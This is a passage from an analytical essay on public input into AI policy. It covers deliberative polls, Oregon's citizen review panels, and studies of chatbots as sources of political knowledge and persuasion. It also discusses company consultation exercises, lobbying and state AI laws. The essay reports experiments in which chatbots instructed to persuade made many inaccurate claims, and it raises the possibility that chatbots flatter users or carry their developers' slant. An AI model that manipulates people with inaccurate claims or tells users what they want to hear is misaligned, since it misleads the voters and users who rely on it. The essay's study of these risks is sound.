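Participants also influence one another. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, so people had not merely changed what they said in front of the group.

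Sharing arguments can have this effect without any social pressure. Suppose six liberals each know three arguments for a climate treaty and one against it, and no two people know the same argument. After they talk, each knows 18 arguments for the treaty and six against. The ratio is still three to one, but the lead has grown from two arguments to 12. Someone who counts every argument as fresh evidence will feel much surer, even though the group has heard only what its liberal members happened to know.

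Fishkin's deliberative polls have not shown this pattern. In 21 of them, researchers measured how each small group's average opinion changed on each issue, giving 2,601 cases. The average moved towards the nearer extreme in about 45% of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually only by a little. Many individuals changed their minds, so these results were not simply due to participants keeping their old views.

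These polls differed from the Colorado experiment in several ways. Organisers randomly assigned people to mixed groups, gave them balanced briefings, and provided moderators and competing experts. They also asked for private answers, while the Colorado groups tried to agree on a joint position. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) helps to separate the effects of these features. Its experiment sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to like-minded discussions with or without rules for good deliberation. Only the groups without rules became more extreme. Such rules may therefore prevent polarisation even when everyone starts on the same side, although this was a single experiment on one topic.

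Randomly assigned groups are less likely to contain opposing views on AI than on party politics. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. If an organiser drew groups of eight at random from that population, about 40% of the groups would have at least six members who thought AI was moving too fast, and about half would have nobody who thought it was moving too slowly. Such groups would need the briefing or the experts to supply the missing arguments.

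A group can also avoid becoming more divided and still follow a slanted briefing. If everyone's support for a proposal rises by two points, the spread of opinion stays the same. *Beyond Polarization* therefore measures whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which, if no two people give the same answer, is

τ = (pairs of people in the same order before and after − pairs that switched order) / all pairs

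If everyone moves up by two points, τ is 1 because no pair switches order, whereas τ is 0 if half the pairs switch. A large change in average opinion with τ close to 1 would be a good reason to recheck the briefing, though sound evidence could also move everyone the same way.

### Pressure to agree

Somin worries that deliberation encourages "preference falsification", in which people hide unpopular opinions to avoid offending others. Unlike voters, panel members have to disagree with their neighbours openly. Many people find it difficult to speak up even when the subject isn't controversial. Somin reports that in small Vermont towns where everyone has the right to speak at the annual meeting, about 20% of registered voters attend and only 7% speak.

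Deliberative polls reduce this pressure by collecting answers privately and not asking groups to agree. Citizens' assemblies that write joint recommendations have more trouble avoiding it, because a member who keeps objecting may hold up everyone else. But a private questionnaire protects only a member's final answer. If the only person in a group who thinks AI is developing too slowly says nothing, the others never hear the reasons for that view. More than a third of random groups of eight drawn from the AP-NORC population would have exactly one such person.

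*Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that group dynamics and the choice of members distort assemblies even when the organisers have no agenda. It found that assemblies were poor predictors of the popular votes that followed. This is weak evidence of distortion, because most voters had not heard what the assembly heard, and an assembly that always matched the voters would add little. But the mismatch does not show that members learned something either, since members conforming to the group could also have caused it.

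Organisers can help a lone dissenter be heard. Before the discussion starts, they could ask every member to write down the strongest argument on each side, then give all the groups the full list without names. Each group would then have to consider the case for faster AI development, even if none of its members wanted to defend it.

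## Informing the wider public through voter guides and AI assistants

A panel informs its own members but almost no one else. Most people who vote on AI laws or live with a company's release decisions will never sit on one, so somebody would have to make learning easier for them too. Oregon has tried this by having a small panel of voters study a ballot measure and write a summary for other voters. AI assistants could do it on a much larger scale because they can explain a bill to anyone in seconds. However, the companies that build them have a stake in what the public thinks about AI.

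### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregonians can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. Under the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began as a trial in 2010 and became permanent the next year, a panel of voters studies one of these measures and writes a one-page statement about it. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to registered voters. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, each panel has 18 to 24 members, whom a state commission selects to match the state's voters on residence, party, voting history and age. The commission pays them for each day they serve. They meet for three to five consecutive days and normally give supporters and opponents equal time.

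In *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues describe two panels they observed in August 2012. Members spent Monday learning about the process and the measure. On Tuesday both campaigns made their case, and on Wednesday members questioned witnesses they had picked from a list prepared by the organisers and the campaigns. They spent the last two days hearing closing arguments and writing. The panel on private casinos reported that economists disagreed about the long-term effect on Oregon's economy. It also gave the main arguments on each side and disclosed that 17 of its 24 members opposed the measure.

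Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that voters short of time would do better to follow people like themselves who have studied an issue than to follow a party. This partly answers Somin's objection that shortcuts work only for people who already know a good deal. Readers of the panel's statement do not need to know which official controls which policy, but they do need some reason to think the panel heard a fair case.

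### What readers learned and how they voted

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether the panels' statements improve voters' knowledge. It pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews in Oregon and four other states. The experiments randomly varied what 10,872 registered voters read before answering true-or-false questions about a ballot measure. Reading the panel's statement raised scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, which would put the average reader ahead of about 57% of non-readers.

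People who had not seen the statement answered 44% of questions correctly. The paper reports about 60% for those who had read it, but it also reports a gain of about ten percentage points, which would make the figure 54%. The lower figure fits the effect size better. Some of the experiments also compared the statement with the guide that state officials write. The two rows below cover different sets of measures.

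| Comparison | Correct answers with the official guide only | Correct answers with the panel's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement instead of the guide | 44% | 50% |
| Statement as well as the guide | 49% | 60% |

Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the statements. Readers did significantly worse than non-readers on three of the 69 claims that the researchers could test properly, though with so many tests, this could be due to chance.

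These experiments showed people the statement, but in a real election voters have to open the pamphlet to see it. In a 2012 phone survey by Knobloch and colleagues, 53% of those who had voted said they had read the statement on casinos and 44% the one on a corporate tax refund. If 44% of voters read a statement and each reader gains ten points, average knowledge among all voters rises by about four points. The gain is modest, but producing a statement takes only 24 people and five days of work. About two thirds of readers found the statements helpful, although on average they trusted them only "a little".

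The clearest evidence on votes comes from the first review, in 2010, which considered a measure to lengthen minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and require jail for repeat drunk drivers. In September, polls put support at 67% to 73%, but the panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3 after hearing about consequences that even its supporters had not fully considered. Gastil reports that in an experiment, reading the panel's statement doubled the number of voters who leaned against the measure, though it still passed. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) analysed the experiment alongside a separate phone survey, which gave more mixed results.

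This was also the only one of the 13 reviews for which the pooled analysis found no gain in factual accuracy, although the 2018 paper had reported an effect on knowledge. Some readers may have changed their minds mainly because 21 of 24 fellow voters had rejected the measure. Following a trusted group saves time, but a panel misled by a slanted briefing could pass its mistake on to hundreds of thousands of people.

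The review also depends on funding and on initiatives qualifying for the ballot. In its early years, the commission ran on gifts and grants, with no support from the state's general fund, according to the Oregon Legislature. In 2026, no citizens' initiative qualified for Oregon's November ballot for the first time since 1966, News From The States reported. A panel limited to ballot initiatives would have had nothing to review that year, regardless of how many decisions AI companies were making.

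### Whether chatbots raise political knowledge

Some voters already ask chatbots about politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up information relevant to their vote. But when asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 54% named television and only 9% named chatbots. Much political use of chatbots is also practical and does not necessarily involve studying policy, as when someone wants help with a tax form. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that seeking information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5% of users' political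 messages.

Luettgau and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. On the topics they researched, they came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the two tools helped almost equally. In further tests on 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to support users' existing views or to argue for one side made no detectable difference.

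The chatbot cut the average research time from 19.8 minutes to 17.9. For someone who values time at $20 an hour, that lowers the cost of research from $6.61 to $5.98. The average American voter's expected personal return on research was less than one ten-thousandth of a cent, so a self-interested voter would still have no reason to start.

American evidence is similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

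Chatbots may be more useful for finding answers in a long document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the official 144-page guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot that answered from it. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, chatbot users were right 89% of the time, compared with 76% for those given the guide. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident of a wrong answer. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on easy questions. A week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz taken without either source. Forgetting may not matter much, since voters can ask a chatbot again while they fill in their ballots. However, the experiment found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

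### How chatbots and deliberative polls change opinions

When a chatbot changes someone's opinion, it is hard to say whether the change is an improvement. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used deliberative polls as a standard for judging such changes. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Of these proposals, 36 came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. The other 29, on taxes, benefits, energy and voting, came from three America in One Room polls held between 2019 and 2022.

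Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes.

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Among those who discussed policy, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, and people often give slightly different ratings when they answer a question twice, so the averages are larger than the conversations' actual effect. Views still shifted significantly more than in the control group, and about 44% of participants said the chatbot had changed their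 views.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after chatbot conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both sets of proposals, and the researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. A ten-minute chat therefore moved average opinion in broadly the same direction as a weekend of briefings and discussion, but it did not bring people's views closer together.

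| Change in opinion (0–10 scale) | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between average Democrat and average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

The spread did not increase significantly more than in the control group, so the safer conclusion is that chatbots failed to reduce disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that members of a deliberative poll all read the same briefing and meet people who disagree with them, while a chatbot conversation follows one person's questions.

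Agreement with a deliberative poll is also an imperfect sign of good influence, because the poll's organisers choose what its members read. At Meta's forum, most changes in American opinion did not clearly differ from those in the control group, so some of the shifts in the benchmark may have had little to do with deliberation. Such random noise would normally make a match harder to detect rather than create one, but chatbots and briefings may draw on the same published material, so both could repeat its mistakes.

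### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

A company or campaign group could also build a chatbot to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. They told the models to argue for a given position and then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The average conversation moved opinion by about nine points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

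Instructing chatbots to use facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. When the researchers combined everything that made a chatbot more persuasive, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

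The number of claims seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether they were false. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The most persuasive conditions reached about 22 claims per conversation. Few listeners could check that many during a short chat, so they could easily come away with several false beliefs as well as a new opinion.

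These results are compatible with those of Luettgau and colleagues, who found no harm from a chatbot told to argue for one side, because the researchers measured different outcomes. Luettgau and colleagues had participants research particular facts and measured whether they believed those facts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies, which a chatbot can change by choosing which facts to mention.

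Professional persuaders may soon struggle to compete with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was the most persuasive. Campaigns also don't need a frontier company's help to build persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by training a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. Groups on any side of the AI debate could do the same.

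### AI as a moderator

AI can also help people deliberate with one another. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. Members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

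*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), and the revised statements gave minority views slightly more than proportional weight. The advantage over human mediators is modest, but the system can also serve far more groups at once.

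A statement that everyone endorses may have little content. Nearly any group could agree that companies should test powerful models thoroughly before release, but they could still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before a company should withhold it. An AI mediator that looks for agreement may steer people away from the disagreements a company most needs to know about.

People also have doubts about joining discussions that use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would perform them. People were less willing to take part when an AI did the work, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected the discussion to be worse. The reluctance was strongest among those who saw large risks or few benefits in AI. An AI moderator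 on an AI policy panel could therefore keep away many of the people most worried about the subject. However, participants were answering a hypothetical question, and they might feel differently after trying a good AI moderator.

AI mediators save organisers more time than they save participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes AI delegates that would deliberate on people's behalf. But someone who has never thought about who should pay for the harm an AI model causes has no considered view for a delegate to represent, and checking what the delegate said would take up much of the time saved.

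### Attention and trust still cost something

AI assistants make information easier to find and understand, but users still have to think of a question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it. The BallotBot experiment measured how burdensome this feels by asking participants how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question about their ballot measure. The average was about 45 cents, and having the chatbot instead of the guide made no significant difference. Among people who had known little about the measure beforehand and had seen their score on an earlier quiz, the chatbot reduced the amount by six cents.

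Saving six cents or two minutes gives a self-interested voter little more reason to study the issues, and an altruist already had reason to spend a few hours on them. Chatbots are therefore most useful to people who already want to learn, whether from public spirit or curiosity.

Chatbots may also encourage curiosity once a conversation has begun. Ash and colleagues let participants look up a question of their own for no extra pay, and those with the chatbot spent about 44 seconds on it, compared with 25 for those with the guide. About 12% of chatbot users also clicked through to information about another measure, compared with 7% of guide users. But chatbot users were not significantly more likely to return in the following week than guide users, about 13% of whom reopened the guide.

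A chatbot can reduce radical ignorance by mentioning something the user did not ask about and might never find by searching for a particular fact, but only after the user has raised the subject. The benefits may also go mainly to people who already use AI. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting advice chatbot, daily chatbot users were more likely to report learning a lot than people who rarely or never used one, though self-reports are weak evidence of learning.

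Of the obstacles to becoming informed, deciding whom to trust may be the hardest to remove. People who need to ask a chatbot about AI policy usually can't reliably spot a bad answer. Oregon's panels reduce this problem by giving every voter the same public statement, so campaigners and journalists can criticize its mistakes. They can't do this with a chatbot's answers, which each user receives privately.

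### When millions of people ask the same few models

Asking a second chatbot offers some protection, but less if both make the same mistakes. In DeliberationBench, the six models influenced opinion in very similar ways, with no significant differences between them on any of the 12 topics after correcting for multiple tests. Users still rated the models quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, so an assistant that feels different may shift people's opinions in the same direction.

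Averaging votes does not remove an error that many voters share, and a fairly small group can change the result. Suppose a million voters each have a 51% chance of choosing the better of two AI bills, which almost guarantees that the better bill wins. If 13% of them, the share of British voters who consulted chatbots in 2024, took the same bad advice and their chance fell to 40%, the average across all voters would fall to 49.6%, and the worse bill would almost always win. Good advice could have the opposite effect. If voters started at 49% and the same 13% rose to 60%, the average would be 50.4%, and the better bill would almost always win. Widespread use of a few models therefore makes elections depend more on whether those models are right.

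### Advice on AI policy from AI companies

A shared error is especially likely to go unnoticed if it suits everyone who builds the models. Oregon's review commission may not accept money from for-profit corporations, unions or political action committees. But a voter who asks ChatGPT or Claude whether the government should approve new models before release gets an answer from a product made by a company that would be subject to that requirement.

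The company could influence the answer without lying. Its model could describe the drawbacks of delay in detail and the danger of early release in only a sentence. This could happen unintentionally if the staff who judge the model's answers during training share their employer's view of regulation. A company worried about accusations of bias might instead train its model to say almost nothing useful on the subject.

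The six models in DeliberationBench came from six competing developers, so their similarity is some evidence against a slant towards any one company. It is little evidence against a slant that favours the whole industry. All six companies might prefer weaker liability rules, and comparing their models would not reveal a shared bias. The deliberative polls provide an outside standard, but none of their 36 proposals on AI covers when a company should release a model or who should pay if it causes a disaster.

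Independent researchers could run the same test with proposals on release and liability, using polls that AI companies had not sponsored. They would have to repeat the test as models changed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinion and by 12.5 points in the share of their claims that were accurate.

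The two approaches could also be combined, with a citizens' panel publishing its statement and the evidence it heard, and a chatbot answering voters' questions from that material, as BallotBot did with California's voter guide. Voters would get quick answers about evidence that critics had been able to challenge in public. If the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, as BallotBot did, the company's training could still affect which evidence voters saw first.

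## What AI companies and lawmakers do with public opinion

Even well-informed public opinion affects decisions only if a company or legislature acts on it. Uptake, the extent to which public input changes a decision, is hard to measure because a company that adopts a popular proposal may have been planning it anyway. The best evidence comes from companies that published their rules both before and after consulting people.

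### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

In its 2025 survey of about 1,000 people, OpenAI compared how participants ranked four possible responses with how its model GPT-5 Thinking ranked them using the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case a typical participant and the model put about five of the six possible pairs in the same order, compared with an average of three for random rankings.

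The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec fits people's views. The Spec leaves many cases open, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 Thinking on data about human preferences. Where the rules were vague, the model may have ranked responses by what people usually like and agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the rules.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept the ones that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written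 explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want an assistant to notice an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher cannot read explanations from a million people.

Staff then weighed the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy, products already in development, and risks that no participant could see in a single conversation. OpenAI was least willing to change rules at the "platform" level, then the highest. The rules on political manipulation and erotica, where the public disagreed most with OpenAI, were both at that level in April 2025.

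OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, describes a change OpenAI adopted to its rule on political persuasion. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content", including content about a particular politician, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The October edition (2025) allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any political topic, with the same condition. Both editions include a speech in favour of a candidate as an example of what the model should write. The change made the rule clearer but seems to have allowed little new content.

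Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political messages to particular people. OpenAI refused because campaigns could use this to target individuals on a huge scale, according to OwnYourAI. The objection was reasonable, since someone judging one letter to a neighbour cannot see the effect of ten million letters that each play on a different reader's fears.

A large share of participants supported letting adults generate erotica. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but put it off until it had better safeguards. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT, due in December. OpenAI delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, some staff thought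 the feature did not fit the company's mission, and some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the risk. OpenAI's age-estimation system also misjudged about one in ten users. If the error rate was the same for children, the system would have treated about one in ten of them as adults.

The survey was weak evidence against shelving the feature, because participants had ranked erotic responses without having to consider children's safety. A match between a survey and a company's plans is also poor evidence that the survey influenced the company. The adult mode Altman announced matched what participants had asked for, but OpenAI had been considering the idea since at least 2024.

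The October edition includes a new example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy", the attempt to change someone's sexuality or gender identity, as unscientific. The example may have come from the survey, since criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas of disagreement. But OpenAI also rewrote many other examples between the two editions, often replacing a flat refusal with partial help, so readers cannot tell by comparing the texts which changes came from the public.

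OpenAI had already run pilot studies on a similar scale, with about 1,000 people, and these informed some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The company also released the data from its later survey, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the answers. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment, its name for this work, but reported no new survey.

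### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people one another's statements and groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 short statements about how the chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person.

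To screen out uninformed participants, the organisers invited only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In trials without this screening, participants were confused and submitted statements unrelated to AI. The organisers meant the final group to match American adults on age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had paid no attention to AI.

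The organisers also made many choices between the vote and the final rules. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, including one that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. That left 275 statements. Anthropic then kept only those with enough support in both of the main opinion groups, combined similar ones and reworded them for training. This left out the questions on which people disagreed most, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

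About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

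In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*. Under this principle, the models should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This is unusually good evidence that a company adopted public input, because Anthropic had published its earlier principles and named the exercise as the source of the new one.

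In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer explanation of how it wants Claude to behave and why, but described no new process for public input. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2026), argues that Anthropic proved democratic input could work and then ignored it. The Claude 3 principle is a small exception.

Abiri also treats the 50% overlap between the constitutions as 50% divergence. This makes the disagreement sound larger than it was, because two lists can differ without contradicting each other. A company might leave out accessibility because it had not thought of it. Abiri's stronger argument is that by publishing its constitution, Anthropic lets outsiders see its rules but gives them no power to change them.

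A constitution written entirely by the public would also have left some important decisions untouched. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models and does not fully cover some of its specialised models. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By Abiri's account, these limits were in Anthropic's contract, and the constitution played no part in the dispute. Abiri thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, so that the outcome does not depend on one chief executive's courage.

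### Meta's forums and its later products

Meta's participants spent more time on the questions than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but it is harder to find a product that changed as a result. In January 2025, Meta let its assistant remember details from users' chats and let users delete those memories, which fits what participants in the 2023 forum wanted.

But OpenAI had begun testing a similar feature, which also let users delete memories, in February 2024. Meta might have followed its competitor even without a forum. To show that the forum made a difference, Meta would have to publish what its designers were planning before it and what they changed afterwards.

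The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have documented were also easy to make. OpenAI clarified a rule, and Anthropic added a principle that few customers were likely to oppose. In these exercises, neither company asked the public whether it should delay a release or give up a profitable product, so the results don't show what a company would do if the public wanted something expensive.

### Why a few companies can out-organise millions of people

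Companies have good reason to lobby because a law can impose costs they would not accept voluntarily. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake for each member often organises better than a large group with more at stake in total. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including people who did nothing to help, so each member would rather let the others contribute.

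Suppose a group has n members who would share equally in a benefit worth V. A campaign costing K would raise the chance of getting that benefit by q. A self-interested member would pay for the whole campaign alone only if

q × V / n > K

A hypothetical AI safety law would cost five companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $3.4 billion, and the companies would lose $1 billion. If a $10 million campaign for or against the law changed its chance of passing by ten percentage points, a campaign against it would save each company an expected $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. A campaign in favour would be worth an expected $340 million to the public as a whole but only $1 to each citizen, so no self-interested citizen would pay for it.

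This problem is separate from rational ignorance. Every citizen could understand the law perfectly and still leave the campaigning to someone else.

The public can overcome the problem in some circumstances. A rich donor who cares about other people's safety may pay for a campaign that benefits everyone. Companies may also disagree about a proposed law, since one that already tests its models carefully could gain if its rivals had to do the same. Local disputes are even easier to organise around. A large data centre may affect one town's water and electricity, so each resident has more at stake than a typical voter does in a national liability rule, and opponents live close enough to meet in person. Tucson's rejection of Project Blue fits this pattern.

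Evidence from other areas of American politics gives Olson some support. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on policy. But affluent and average Americans usually wanted the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. Average Americans may often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. Later researchers found 185 cases in the same data where majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed. The rich got their way in 53% of them, and the middle class in 47%.

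### AI in the 2026 US elections

Most of the money in the 2026 campaign came from the kind of donors Olson's argument would predict. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. These figures are early commitments, not each side's total spending by November. AI companies were divided, and some of the money on the safety side came from a company with its own interest in the rules.

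Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and that pro-safety groups did well. The industry's groups had committed more money early on, so this is evidence against the idea that money alone decides AI policy. It does not show that the safety groups' advertising won votes, because some campaign groups prefer to support candidates who are likely to win anyway. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so any group that had backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful.

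*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), reports that candidates of both parties made AI a campaign issue, talking about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Public opinion probably influenced which subjects they chose, since candidates have a reason to talk about what worries voters. Voters can also judge these subjects partly from their own bills, jobs and families, whereas they have no such experience to help them judge whether an AI model can evade monitoring.

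Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. When a ballot measure is binding, it is clear whether voters changed the decision, though they may have misunderstood what they were deciding. A congressional election is much harder to interpret. For example, a voter who chose a Democrat because of health care costs also helped elect a Congress that is more likely to regulate AI.

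The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so any effect on federal law can only be forecast. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump would have to sign it or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Hearings are more likely early on, because a committee can hold them without the president's agreement.

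### What the state laws show

About two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and several states have passed laws on frontier AI, but it is uncertain whether public opinion led to those laws. In California, polls commissioned by a group that favoured regulation found majority support for SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later, he signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which relies mainly on disclosure.

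Majorities favoured regulation throughout, so public opinion can't easily explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The second bill required less of companies, followed a report from experts whom Newsom had convened, and was endorsed by Anthropic. Public concern may have made it harder for Newsom to do nothing after the veto, but the experts and companies seem to have had more influence over what the law required.

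A bill can change substantially after legislators pass it, as New York's RAISE Act did. The version passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. From January 2027, the law will still require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

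Organised interests have their greatest advantage on details such as the size of a fine. A voter may know that the governor signed an AI safety law and be satisfied, unaware that the fine fell by 90%, but a company's lawyers will know about the cut. Public support for regulation may have helped the bill pass, and industry pressure may have weakened it, but polls and the final text can't prove either claim.

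In July 2026, Illinois went further than California by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That a later state added new duties suggests that companies don't always get the weakest rules available. A federal law that overrode the state laws would help companies by letting them concentrate their lobbying on Congress instead of fighting state by state.

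### Ireland and the call for an assembly on AI

An Irish parliamentary committee has repeatedly called for a citizens' assembly on AI. The committee can only recommend an assembly. Creating one takes a resolution of both houses of parliament and, in practice, the government's support.

Ireland provides unusually good evidence of what a citizens' assembly can achieve. In 2016, parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider five subjects, including abortion and fixed-term parliaments. The government promised to respond to each recommendation. The assembly recommended much wider access to abortion, a parliamentary committee agreed with most of its advice, and 66.4% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban in a referendum in May 2018. The assembly also recommended fixed-term parliaments, but Ireland still does not have them.

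The same members made both recommendations under the same rules, so the assembly's design cannot explain why only one succeeded. Campaigners had spent decades trying to change the abortion law, while few people were demanding fixed-term parliaments, which would have taken away the head of government's power to choose election dates. An assembly on AI would probably have more influence on an issue that voters were already pressing politicians to address, such as children's use of chatbots, than on one that few had heard of.

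### What gives public input a better chance

A mandate (a commitment to act on the result), a duty to respond to the result, good timing and a specific question all seem to help. The cases below had different combinations of these features.

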